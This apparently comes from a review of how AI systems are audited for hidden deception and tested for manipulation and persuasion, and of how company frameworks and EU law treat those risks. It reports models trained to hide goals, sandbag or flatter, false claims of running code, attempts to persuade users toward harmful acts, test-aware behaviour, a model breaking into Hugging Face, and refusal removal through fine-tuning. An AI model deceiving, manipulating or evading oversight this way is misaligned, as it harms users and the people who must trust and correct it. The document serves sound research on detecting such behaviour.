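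It is also unclear how persuasive a critic needs to be. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study that used selection as an easier substitute for training. Adding a critic made the results more accurate, but optimising the critic to win added little. Having a critic at all may matter more than having a very persuasive one. Restricting the study to mathematics was also sensible, because the researchers could see when the judge had been fooled, and skill at critiquing algebra is of little use for fraud.

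Nobody knows yet whether debate will keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) favours debate, but also describes a comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, though all four methods succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

### Looking for a trait that is known to be there

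When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing wrong, the model may be fine or the audit may be poor. Model organisms help separate these possibilities because researchers know which trait they put in and can check whether an auditor finds it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agents", deceptive models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams of human auditors discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In another exercise, auditors who could only converse with the models could not tell which were deliberately underperforming. Exercises like these are hard to repeat because people can't search for a secret they already know.

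AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator and offers 56 models to investigate. Each model has one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and has been trained so that it is unlikely to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the trait is right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
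|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and records of standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that alters the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. The tool meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. If researchers hadn't known each model's real trait, they might have mistaken the extra confessions for successes.

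The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, so an auditor who had practised only on the easiest group would have been far too confident. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Most of these traits are mild, so researchers can test whether an auditor finds a secret without making that secret dangerous. One exception is a model that tries to make users emotionally attached to it, which is closer to manipulation. The investigator reliably found this trait through conversation alone because it showed up in ordinary replies. A model trained to be highly persuasive would probably have added little to this test.

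### Why lying on instruction is not a good enough test

The easiest way to test a lie detector is to tell a model to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show what this test can miss in *Did you lie?*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they compared models told to lie with 13 that had learned to conceal something. One of the 13, for example, acted as though it knew the user was female but denied knowing this when asked.

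Three of their detectors didn't read the model's written reasoning. Two were probes, small programs that look for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes as it writes. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies by trained organisms |
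|---|---|---|
| Probe applied to the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied when the model answers whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a model that read the organisms' reasoning, scored 0.82. That score overstates the detector's ability, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

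Cooney and colleagues then checked whether training had caused the falls in the table. They instructed ordinary models, without special training, to keep the secret about the user's gender. Both the probe applied to the statement and the method that uses unrelated questions still did badly, so a better choice of prompted lie would have exposed their weakness with little effort. But the probe applied to the question about lying scored 0.85 on these prompted versions, and its weakness became apparent only with a trained organism.

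Training better detectors doesn't necessarily require deceptive models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research group FAR.AI trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about three-quarters of them adapted from existing datasets. Most of the rest came from deception games and from models that were instructed, pressured or assigned a disreputable role to make them lie. The probes also use more of a model's internal activity than simpler probes do.

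They tested the probes on two organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and their answers alone did not reveal which. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Across their hidden-goal tests, the probability that a probe would rank a lie above an honest answer reached 99.7%, compared with 75% for the best probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on their own organisms. This large improvement took a few months and came mostly from existing or prompted material, but the organisms were still needed to check that the probes worked.

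### Would a natural deceiver look the same?

Critics object that studying a model trained to deceive may reveal little about one that became deceptive on its own. The trained model may not even be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have come to believe the falsehood, or have learned to repeat it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

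One of their checks used translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. An earlier organism that supposedly believed its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. The new organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with another. This suggests that the belief affected more than their answers in training, though even a model that held it consistently could sometimes avoid revealing it.

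This kind of check is limited because researchers can prove that a model organism is lying only if they can detect its real belief in some setting. The tests therefore can't include the most worrying kind of deceiver, one that hides its real belief in every setting.

Models trained to deceive may also be too easy to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model for one narrow trait changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A trait that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely across that activity. If so, a detector's failure on a model trained to deceive is more informative than its success, provided that the model really has the hidden belief.

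The main reply is that researchers have no collection of highly capable models with known, naturally acquired plans to deceive. They can build more varied artificial models, as AuditBench does, and see which methods work across all of them. They can also test methods that work on artificial models on natural behaviour.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for hidden behaviours by testing how easily a model learns them. They train the model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour, but let only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should pick it up more easily. Their measure is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this restricted training, divided by how strongly it shows it after training in which all the trainable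 parameters can change.

The method first separated purpose-built organisms from ordinary models in cases where ten standard attacks could not. The researchers then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code, a habit nobody had deliberately given it. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, Qwen scored 0.64 for these false claims. It scored 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in it.

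This is good evidence that a method developed on organisms can transfer to natural behaviour, including a natural form of false reporting. But Kane and colleagues did not test a model with a long-term plan to deceive, or compare their method with others in a realistic audit. In a second natural case, probes built by Hollinsworth and colleagues detected lies that widely used open-weight models tell about politically sensitive topics when under pressure. Researchers can run tests like these on deception that already exists in public models, without building a new deceptive model.

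## How do laboratories measure a model's ability and willingness to manipulate?

Laboratories measure a model's ability to manipulate by having it try to change people's minds, and its willingness by counting its attempts or its manipulative tactics. The two measures don't reliably rise together. In Google DeepMind's largest study, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing manipulative tactics, but hardly increased the number of people persuaded on public policy. The tests may also understate what someone determined to misuse a model could do, because researchers can't expose volunteers to its most harmful manipulation and rarely retrain it to be more persuasive before testing.

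### Nine experiments with volunteers

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India, which makes nine experiments. All nine followed the same steps:

1. The volunteer rates an opinion from 0 to 100, such as support for letting the police use live facial recognition in public.
2. The researchers assign the volunteer at random to one of three groups. Two groups discuss the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, while the other group turns over six information cards.
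3. The volunteer rates the opinion again.
4. The volunteer gets two chances to act on it, one of which costs money.
5. The researchers explain the deception in a video and in writing, and check with a quiz that the volunteer has understood.

In both conversation groups, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the volunteer against facial recognition. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one group, while in the other they suggested no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive.

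The cards also argued for one side, so the study measures how much more effective a conversation with the model is than one-sided reading material. The effects would probably have been larger if the comparison group had received no argument at all, as in the non-political chats used in the contest with expert persuaders.

The chances to act involved small sums. In the policy experiments, people could donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group and agree to sign a petition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements and could trade part of their bonus for a trial supply. One pair was a fast-acting sleeping tablet that can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds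 and supplements, and barred people from leaving the browser window to look them up.

### What the odds ratios show

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who don't. Suppose 40 of 100 people change sides after talking with a model, and 25 of 100 change sides after reading cards. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, for the model and 25/75, or 0.33, for the cards. The odds ratio is 0.67/0.33 = 2.0, although only 1.6 times as many people changed sides with the model. A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the cards.

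The table covers people who started out opposed to the position that the model or the cards argued for.

| Subject | Changed sides after cards | After a model with only a goal | After a model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

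The model had its largest advantage in finance. King notes that it was least effective on health, but this is partly because the health cards worked well. They looked like reviews from a focus group, and 46% of people changed sides after reading them. When the researchers told the model to manipulate, it won over a larger share of people on health (55%) than on policy (49%), even though its odds ratio, which compares it with the cards, was lower on health.

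The model with only a goal did badly on health. Among people who already leaned toward the view it was promoting, 50% became much more convinced after talking with it, compared with 58% of those given the cards. Volunteers rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to its instructions, which would make its conversation dull.

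Counting people who change sides also ignores how far each person's belief moved. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 counts as a success for the model, but someone who goes from 5 to 45 doesn't, even though the second shift is 20 times as large. Most of the experiments on political persuasion avoid this problem by measuring the shift in average ratings.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 60% to 62% of the people who talked with the model staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On policy, about 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. The model made no significant difference to donations, or to either action in the health experiments.

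The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. A volunteer who moves money out of the risky fund after a clear explanation of the risk counts the same as one the model frightened into moving it. Some of the large effect in finance may come from such explanations, since people can ask about details in a conversation that a card leaves out.

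Results also varied by country. Volunteers in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to take an action even though fewer of them became more convinced. These differences are a good reason to test in more than one country. But the comparisons combine people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so they don't show that the model manipulates people in one country more easily than in another.

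### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the information around them. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had not.

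A rate per reply can understate people's exposure. If the tactics occurred at random, at least one would appear in 37% of five-reply conversations at the lower rate (1 − 0.912⁵) and in 84% at the higher rate. The true shares are probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

Using more tactics didn't reliably bring more success. On policy, 49% of opponents changed sides when the model was instructed to manipulate and 46% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The instructions helped on health, and in finance they made more people firmer in a preference they already had. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether tactics caused these gains. Permission to deceive might also explain some of them, because the researchers told only the model without manipulation instructions not to deceive.

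People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear backfire, because a model may turn to them when a person is already resisting.

The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched people's labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed some of the difficult cases agreed with the model more than with the other human labellers, but their agreement with the model was still only slightly above chance. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for these errors to explain easily, but neither figure is precise.

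Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated volunteers. The model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when asked to, in 22.3% when given only a goal, and in 1.9% when its task was to help the person decide. The researchers think these rates were higher than with real volunteers mainly because simulated people converse differently. A laboratory that tested only with simulated people would have overestimated how often this model manipulates real people.

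### What Google concluded about Gemini

Google DeepMind used a smaller experiment of the same kind to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro needed extra safeguards before release. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wasn't significantly more effective.

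Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which describes a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The results were also not near the alert threshold, a lower level meant to give early warning. The company bases this decision mainly on efficacy, because the capability level concerns what a model can achieve, not how often it tries.

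An experiment with 610 people can rule out a large increase in persuasiveness from one model to the next but could easily miss a modest one. If each new model were slightly more persuasive than the last, comparing successive models might never show a significant difference, even as the increases added up. Comparing every model with cards, as Google DeepMind does, would reveal this trend if the cards and the type of volunteer stayed the same.

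Outside testers looked at other kinds of willingness. One evaluation used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. Another found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in some limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at avoiding detection. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk.

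### Counting attempts on dangerous topics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measures only whether a model is willing to try to persuade, because no ethics committee would let researchers test whether it can recruit volunteers to a terrorist group. Its test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has 600 statements in six categories, which range from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to clearly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

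For each statement, the researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user that the statement is right. GPT-4o plays the user, whose starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. They talk for three rounds. One model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and another identifies refusals. The researchers don't score whether the simulated user's belief changes, so the result doesn't depend on the simulation reacting as a person would.

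Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the clearly harmful ones, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused, Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o tried for 59 of the 100 statements. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to help directly with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with a crime, but not requests to talk someone else into committing one.

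A test like this can lead to quick improvements. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), the researchers' summary of the project, reports that they told Google about the most extreme results, including an attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join ISIS. Willingness to argue for extreme positions was more than 50 percentage points lower in a later version of Gemini 2.5. The researchers found the problem, and Google began to fix it, without needing a model trained to persuade.

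The results seem fairly robust. People agreed with the judging model on 84% of messages in a sample chosen to include difficult cases. Across five judging models and two simulated users, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the clearly harmful statements stayed between 56% and 74%.

However, the test doesn't measure how strong an attempt to persuade is. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judging model identified the right level only about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they used a yes-or-no answer instead. The test also measures obedience, since the model has explicit instructions to persuade. Obeying them doesn't necessarily mean that a model would manipulate anyone unprompted, and a model might still manipulate people covertly after refusing. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that covert persuasion needs other tests.

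### From word games to influence campaigns

OpenAI's early persuasion tests were much narrower. Kowal and colleagues describe three. In ChangeMyView, some people supplied opinions and others judged how persuasive the model's arguments were, so nobody had to change their own mind. In MakeMePay, one model tried to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tried to get the other to say a keyword. These games were easy to repeat and useful for comparing models, but success at them is weak evidence that a model can influence people.

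Anthropic now tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. It reports the results in its system cards, the documents that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a simulation of several social media platforms where the model can create accounts, publish posts and track how well they do. The model has to keep a campaign going for several simulated weeks, even though the platforms sometimes ban its accounts or limit how fast it can post.

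In one scenario, the model tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for an election candidate. In the other, it tries to inflame divisions between groups within a country. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each difficulty level. The table gives the median scores out of 32 at the highest difficulty level.

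| Helpful-only model | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. The threshold also depends on whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gives them, but the test uses Claude to simulate people.

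Both reasons are sound, but an inconclusive result doesn't mean that the model is safe. When a model nearly maxes out a test, the test can't show the upper limit of its ability. The scores also reflect how well a model can reach an audience, which one-to-one experiments don't measure. Covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up, and a model that can run many accounts for weeks could get around this.

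The finished versions of the models refused both scenarios. Anthropic also tests willingness with 300 election-related requests that break its rules, and Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.7% of them. In longer conversations designed to wear it down, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. When one user kept asking for a list of supporters with made-up identities, the model refused each time but described how someone could compile one.

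A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that this recognition had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Those audits are not persuasion tests, but the Attempt to Persuade Eval and Anthropic's campaigns also use simulated people. A model that recognises them as simulated might refuse in order to look good, or agree because it can see that nobody will get hurt.

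### What experimental ethics keeps out

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they looked for small changes in low-stakes choices as a sign of larger risks. Someone who gives up part of a bonus for an imaginary supplement loses little and learns the truth minutes later. It is hard to know whether these conditions make the results too high or too low. People may be easier to sway about a product they have never heard of than about their savings, but a fraudster can spend weeks on one target instead of one short conversation.

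For ethical reasons, researchers also restrict how a model may try to persuade real people. They could give the model harsher instructions when the volunteers were simulated. Tests therefore tend to use either real people and a restrained model or simulated people and an unrestrained one. No responsible laboratory can directly test an unrestrained model on real people, which is the combination a misuser would use.

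Careful debriefing lets researchers run somewhat riskier experiments. Corrections worked after the conspiracy theory experiments, which suggests that debriefing can undo false beliefs in participants who stay to the end. But a correction would not help someone who had already acted on the belief or been left distressed by the conversation.

The people most at risk are the hardest to include in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where a target may be lonely or unwell and may trust the model for months. King reports that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to run tests involving deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents. The company has released its experimental materials, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on models and populations it hasn't tested.

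### Does an accurate test require building the persuader?

Someone who wants to misuse a model may retrain it as well as prompt it, so an accurate test might also require retraining. But that retraining could produce the dangerous model that the test is meant to guard against.

Removing a model's refusals is different from making it more skilled. Kowal and colleagues removed most of GPT-4o's refusals by retraining it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using a method that got past the company's checks. The original model refused between 9% and 39% of requests to argue for clearly harmful acts, depending on the type of harm, while the retrained one refused at most 2%. The experiment doesn't show that the model's arguments got any better.

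Removing refusals could still make a model more persuasive. If Akbulut and colleagues are right that safety training made Gemini dull when discussing health, someone who removed that training might get a better persuader without teaching it anything about persuasion. Anthropic can test for this at little extra risk because its normal training process already produces helpful-only models, and testing one doesn't make it more capable.

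Prompt-only tests leave out persuasion training, so they can underestimate how persuasive a model could become. The size of the underestimate seems to depend on the model. The 51% gain came from a small open-weight model, and the commercial models gained far less, which suggests that these tests underestimate the strongest models only modestly. But nobody has shown how much reinforcement learning could increase those models' effect on people. In OpenAI's security tests, a prompted attacker stalled while a trained one kept finding new weaknesses, and the same might be true of persuasion.

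Supporters of training a model to persuade can point out that a finding of "threshold not reached" holds only for the methods the tester tried. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer would learn of an underestimate too late to act on it, and the first people to discover the model's full ability might be misusing it.

However, a model trained to persuade could leak, and training it doesn't show how well it works on people. Measuring that would require testing it on volunteers, which raises the ethical problems again and produces more of the human data that a manipulator would most want. If the laboratory tested the model only on simulated targets, it might create the risk of a leak without getting a reliable measurement.

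Laboratories can instead add a safety margin, which takes less work. Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests, when it judges whether a model has reached a critical capability level. Suppose a model moves opinions by 10 points when prompted, and published training methods have added at most 3 points for similar models. A cautious laboratory could treat the model as if it moved opinions by 13 points. However, past gains may not predict what a better training method would achieve.

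How much a laboratory should test depends on what outsiders can do with the model. If they can reach it only through a service that doesn't allow retraining, testing a helpful-only version and adding a safety margin is probably enough. A company that sells fine-tuning needs to test what its customers could do with it, as the GPT-4o result shows. People routinely retrain open-weight models, so there is a good case for trying some persuasion training before releasing one. The developer could limit that training to harmless subjects, compare the retrained model with the original in a small experiment on people, and then delete the retrained model.

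## Do company frameworks and laws treat persuasion as a severe risk?

Some do, but their limits on persuasion are much vaguer than their limits on biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI graded persuasion on a four-level scale in 2023, then removed it from its main safety framework in 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation later that year and still calls it exploratory. European rules ban some manipulative systems and call for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of manipulation. Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, so they place few limits on persuasive models that researchers train but don't release.

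### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own.

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
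| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, or to a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

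The scale reflects the cost of producing persuasive material as well as the model's skill. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce any amount of material up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and had to stop developing it if the risk was still critical.

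Today's models are hard to place on this scale. They have beaten champion debaters in text conversations, which is well above the description of medium, but the scale has no level between a typical person and someone who changes a country. Changing a country usually also takes fame and followers, which a ten-minute conversation doesn't test. The critical level still looks distant, because persuading people to give small amounts to charity, as AI did in one experiment, falls far short of making almost anyone act against their own interest.

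### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A risk must now meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

- It is plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
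- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit its framework's criteria, and that many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cites its definition of severe harm but does not go through the criteria one by one. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

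Persuasion does not easily meet the severity criterion. Fraudsters who used a persuasive AI to take $500 from each victim would need 400 million victims to cause $200 billion of damage. A manipulated election might do enormous harm without causing a death or financial loss that anyone could trace to it. Persuasion fits the "net new" criterion better, because OpenAI argued in 2023 that AI would make skilled persuasion almost free, and the criterion explicitly includes large reductions in cost.

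Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. In place of the persuasion category, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. The company also supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where digital content came from.

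These measures can stop a customer who runs a propaganda campaign through ChatGPT, but they have no effect on someone who copies OpenAI's methods with an open-weight model, because OpenAI can't see that use. Telling people where content came from may also do little to weaken its influence. In the experiment with sponsored books, visible labels made only a small difference.

OpenAI kept part of the old persuasion category under other names. In 2023, it counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) as tests of persuasion. The 2025 framework includes both in "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting full thresholds. One covers models that deceive people to undermine safeguards, and another covers models that carry out long operations by themselves, including social engineering where needed. The framework therefore still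 provides for studying whether a model could deceive the people in charge of it, but no longer for studying whether it could persuade the public.

The two versions also differ on whether OpenAI should train a model to persuade as part of its testing. In the first, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards, which for persuasion would have meant training a persuasive model. In the second, it promises to test a version that rarely refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release the weights. Goldman and Kahn quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update overall but saw the weaker commitment to testing fine-tuned models as a quiet reduction in safety. The change makes some sense for persuasion. If outsiders can't retrain a model, a dangerous version built for testing could be stolen,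 and the test would measure something few of them could do.

### Manipulation returns through regulation

OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that does cover manipulation. Published in May 2026, it explains how the company complies with a Californian law on advanced AI and with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

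OpenAI's new document lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. The manipulation category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Each of the other three risks has three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. The exploratory approach doesn't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. Without a tier for manipulation, it is unclear what result would stop a release.

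The document sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Fraudsters who took $500 from each victim would reach $1 billion after two million victims. But two million separate conversations may not count as a single incident, even if the same persuader conducted all of them. The definition fits an explosion or a cyberattack better than harm that adds up over many small cases.

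Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Because the ban depends on the technique and the harm, not on how persuasive a system is, it would probably cover a chatbot that tricks lonely people out of their savings but would not cover one that wins votes with honest arguments.

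Second, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice describes one way to do this, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories to its safety chapter must assess. Goldman and Kahn reported that, while the Code was a draft, some members of the European Parliament worried it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code is firmer about manipulation, but OpenAI's response shows that a company can list the risk and still rely mainly on monitoring after release, and European regulators must decide whether that is enough.

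Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to follow the Act. Most companies had never tracked persuasion in their own frameworks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (April 2025) that the first version of OpenAI's framework was unusual in including it. He traces the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta, whose framework OpenAI acknowledges as an influence. Anthropic has since begun to compare its models with a threshold for harmful manipulation, and in September 2026 it reported that the result for Claude Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive.

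OpenAI's rules may change again soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing the Preparedness Framework. It was doing so because it had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Neither event gives OpenAI a particular reason to add persuasion back to its rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to Astra, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement since.

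### Google DeepMind's threshold

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of their interactions with it. These changes must also result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

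Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had met these conditions, because the framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or state how large a change counts as substantial. For example, it is unclear whether a shift of 13 points out of 100 on a question about British policy would be enough if most of it disappeared within months. The condition about interactions also seems to leave out propaganda that a model writes and people read without talking to it. Anthropic tests much the same ability to write propaganda in its simulated influence campaigns, so the two companies' thresholds may cover different dangers.

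Google DeepMind kept the label "exploratory" in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, and warned that it might change the manipulation threshold substantially as research develops. That version also added a lower threshold, called the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. It has one for weapons and one for models that could escape human control, but none for manipulation. A model that made fraud much more common without causing harm on a severe scale could therefore stay below the manipulation threshold, though Google's other safety policies would still apply to it.

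In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach the critical level. This is the second level of a scale designed by the research institute RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, staff dedicated to insider threats, and simulated break-ins. Google DeepMind argues against stricter measures that would seriously slow innovation because, in its view, harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse.

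Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for models that can manipulate people as for models that help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, though for different reasons. The level therefore doesn't make manipulation a low priority compared with other kinds of misuse. Google DeepMind reserves higher levels for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, because a thief could use one to develop other dangerous abilities.

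### Would society have time to respond?

Both companies assume that society can notice manipulation and respond before the damage becomes catastrophic. Some evidence supports this. A false belief is easier to reverse than an epidemic. Corrections worked in the conspiracy theory experiments, and most of the AI's effect on policy opinions faded within months without any correction.

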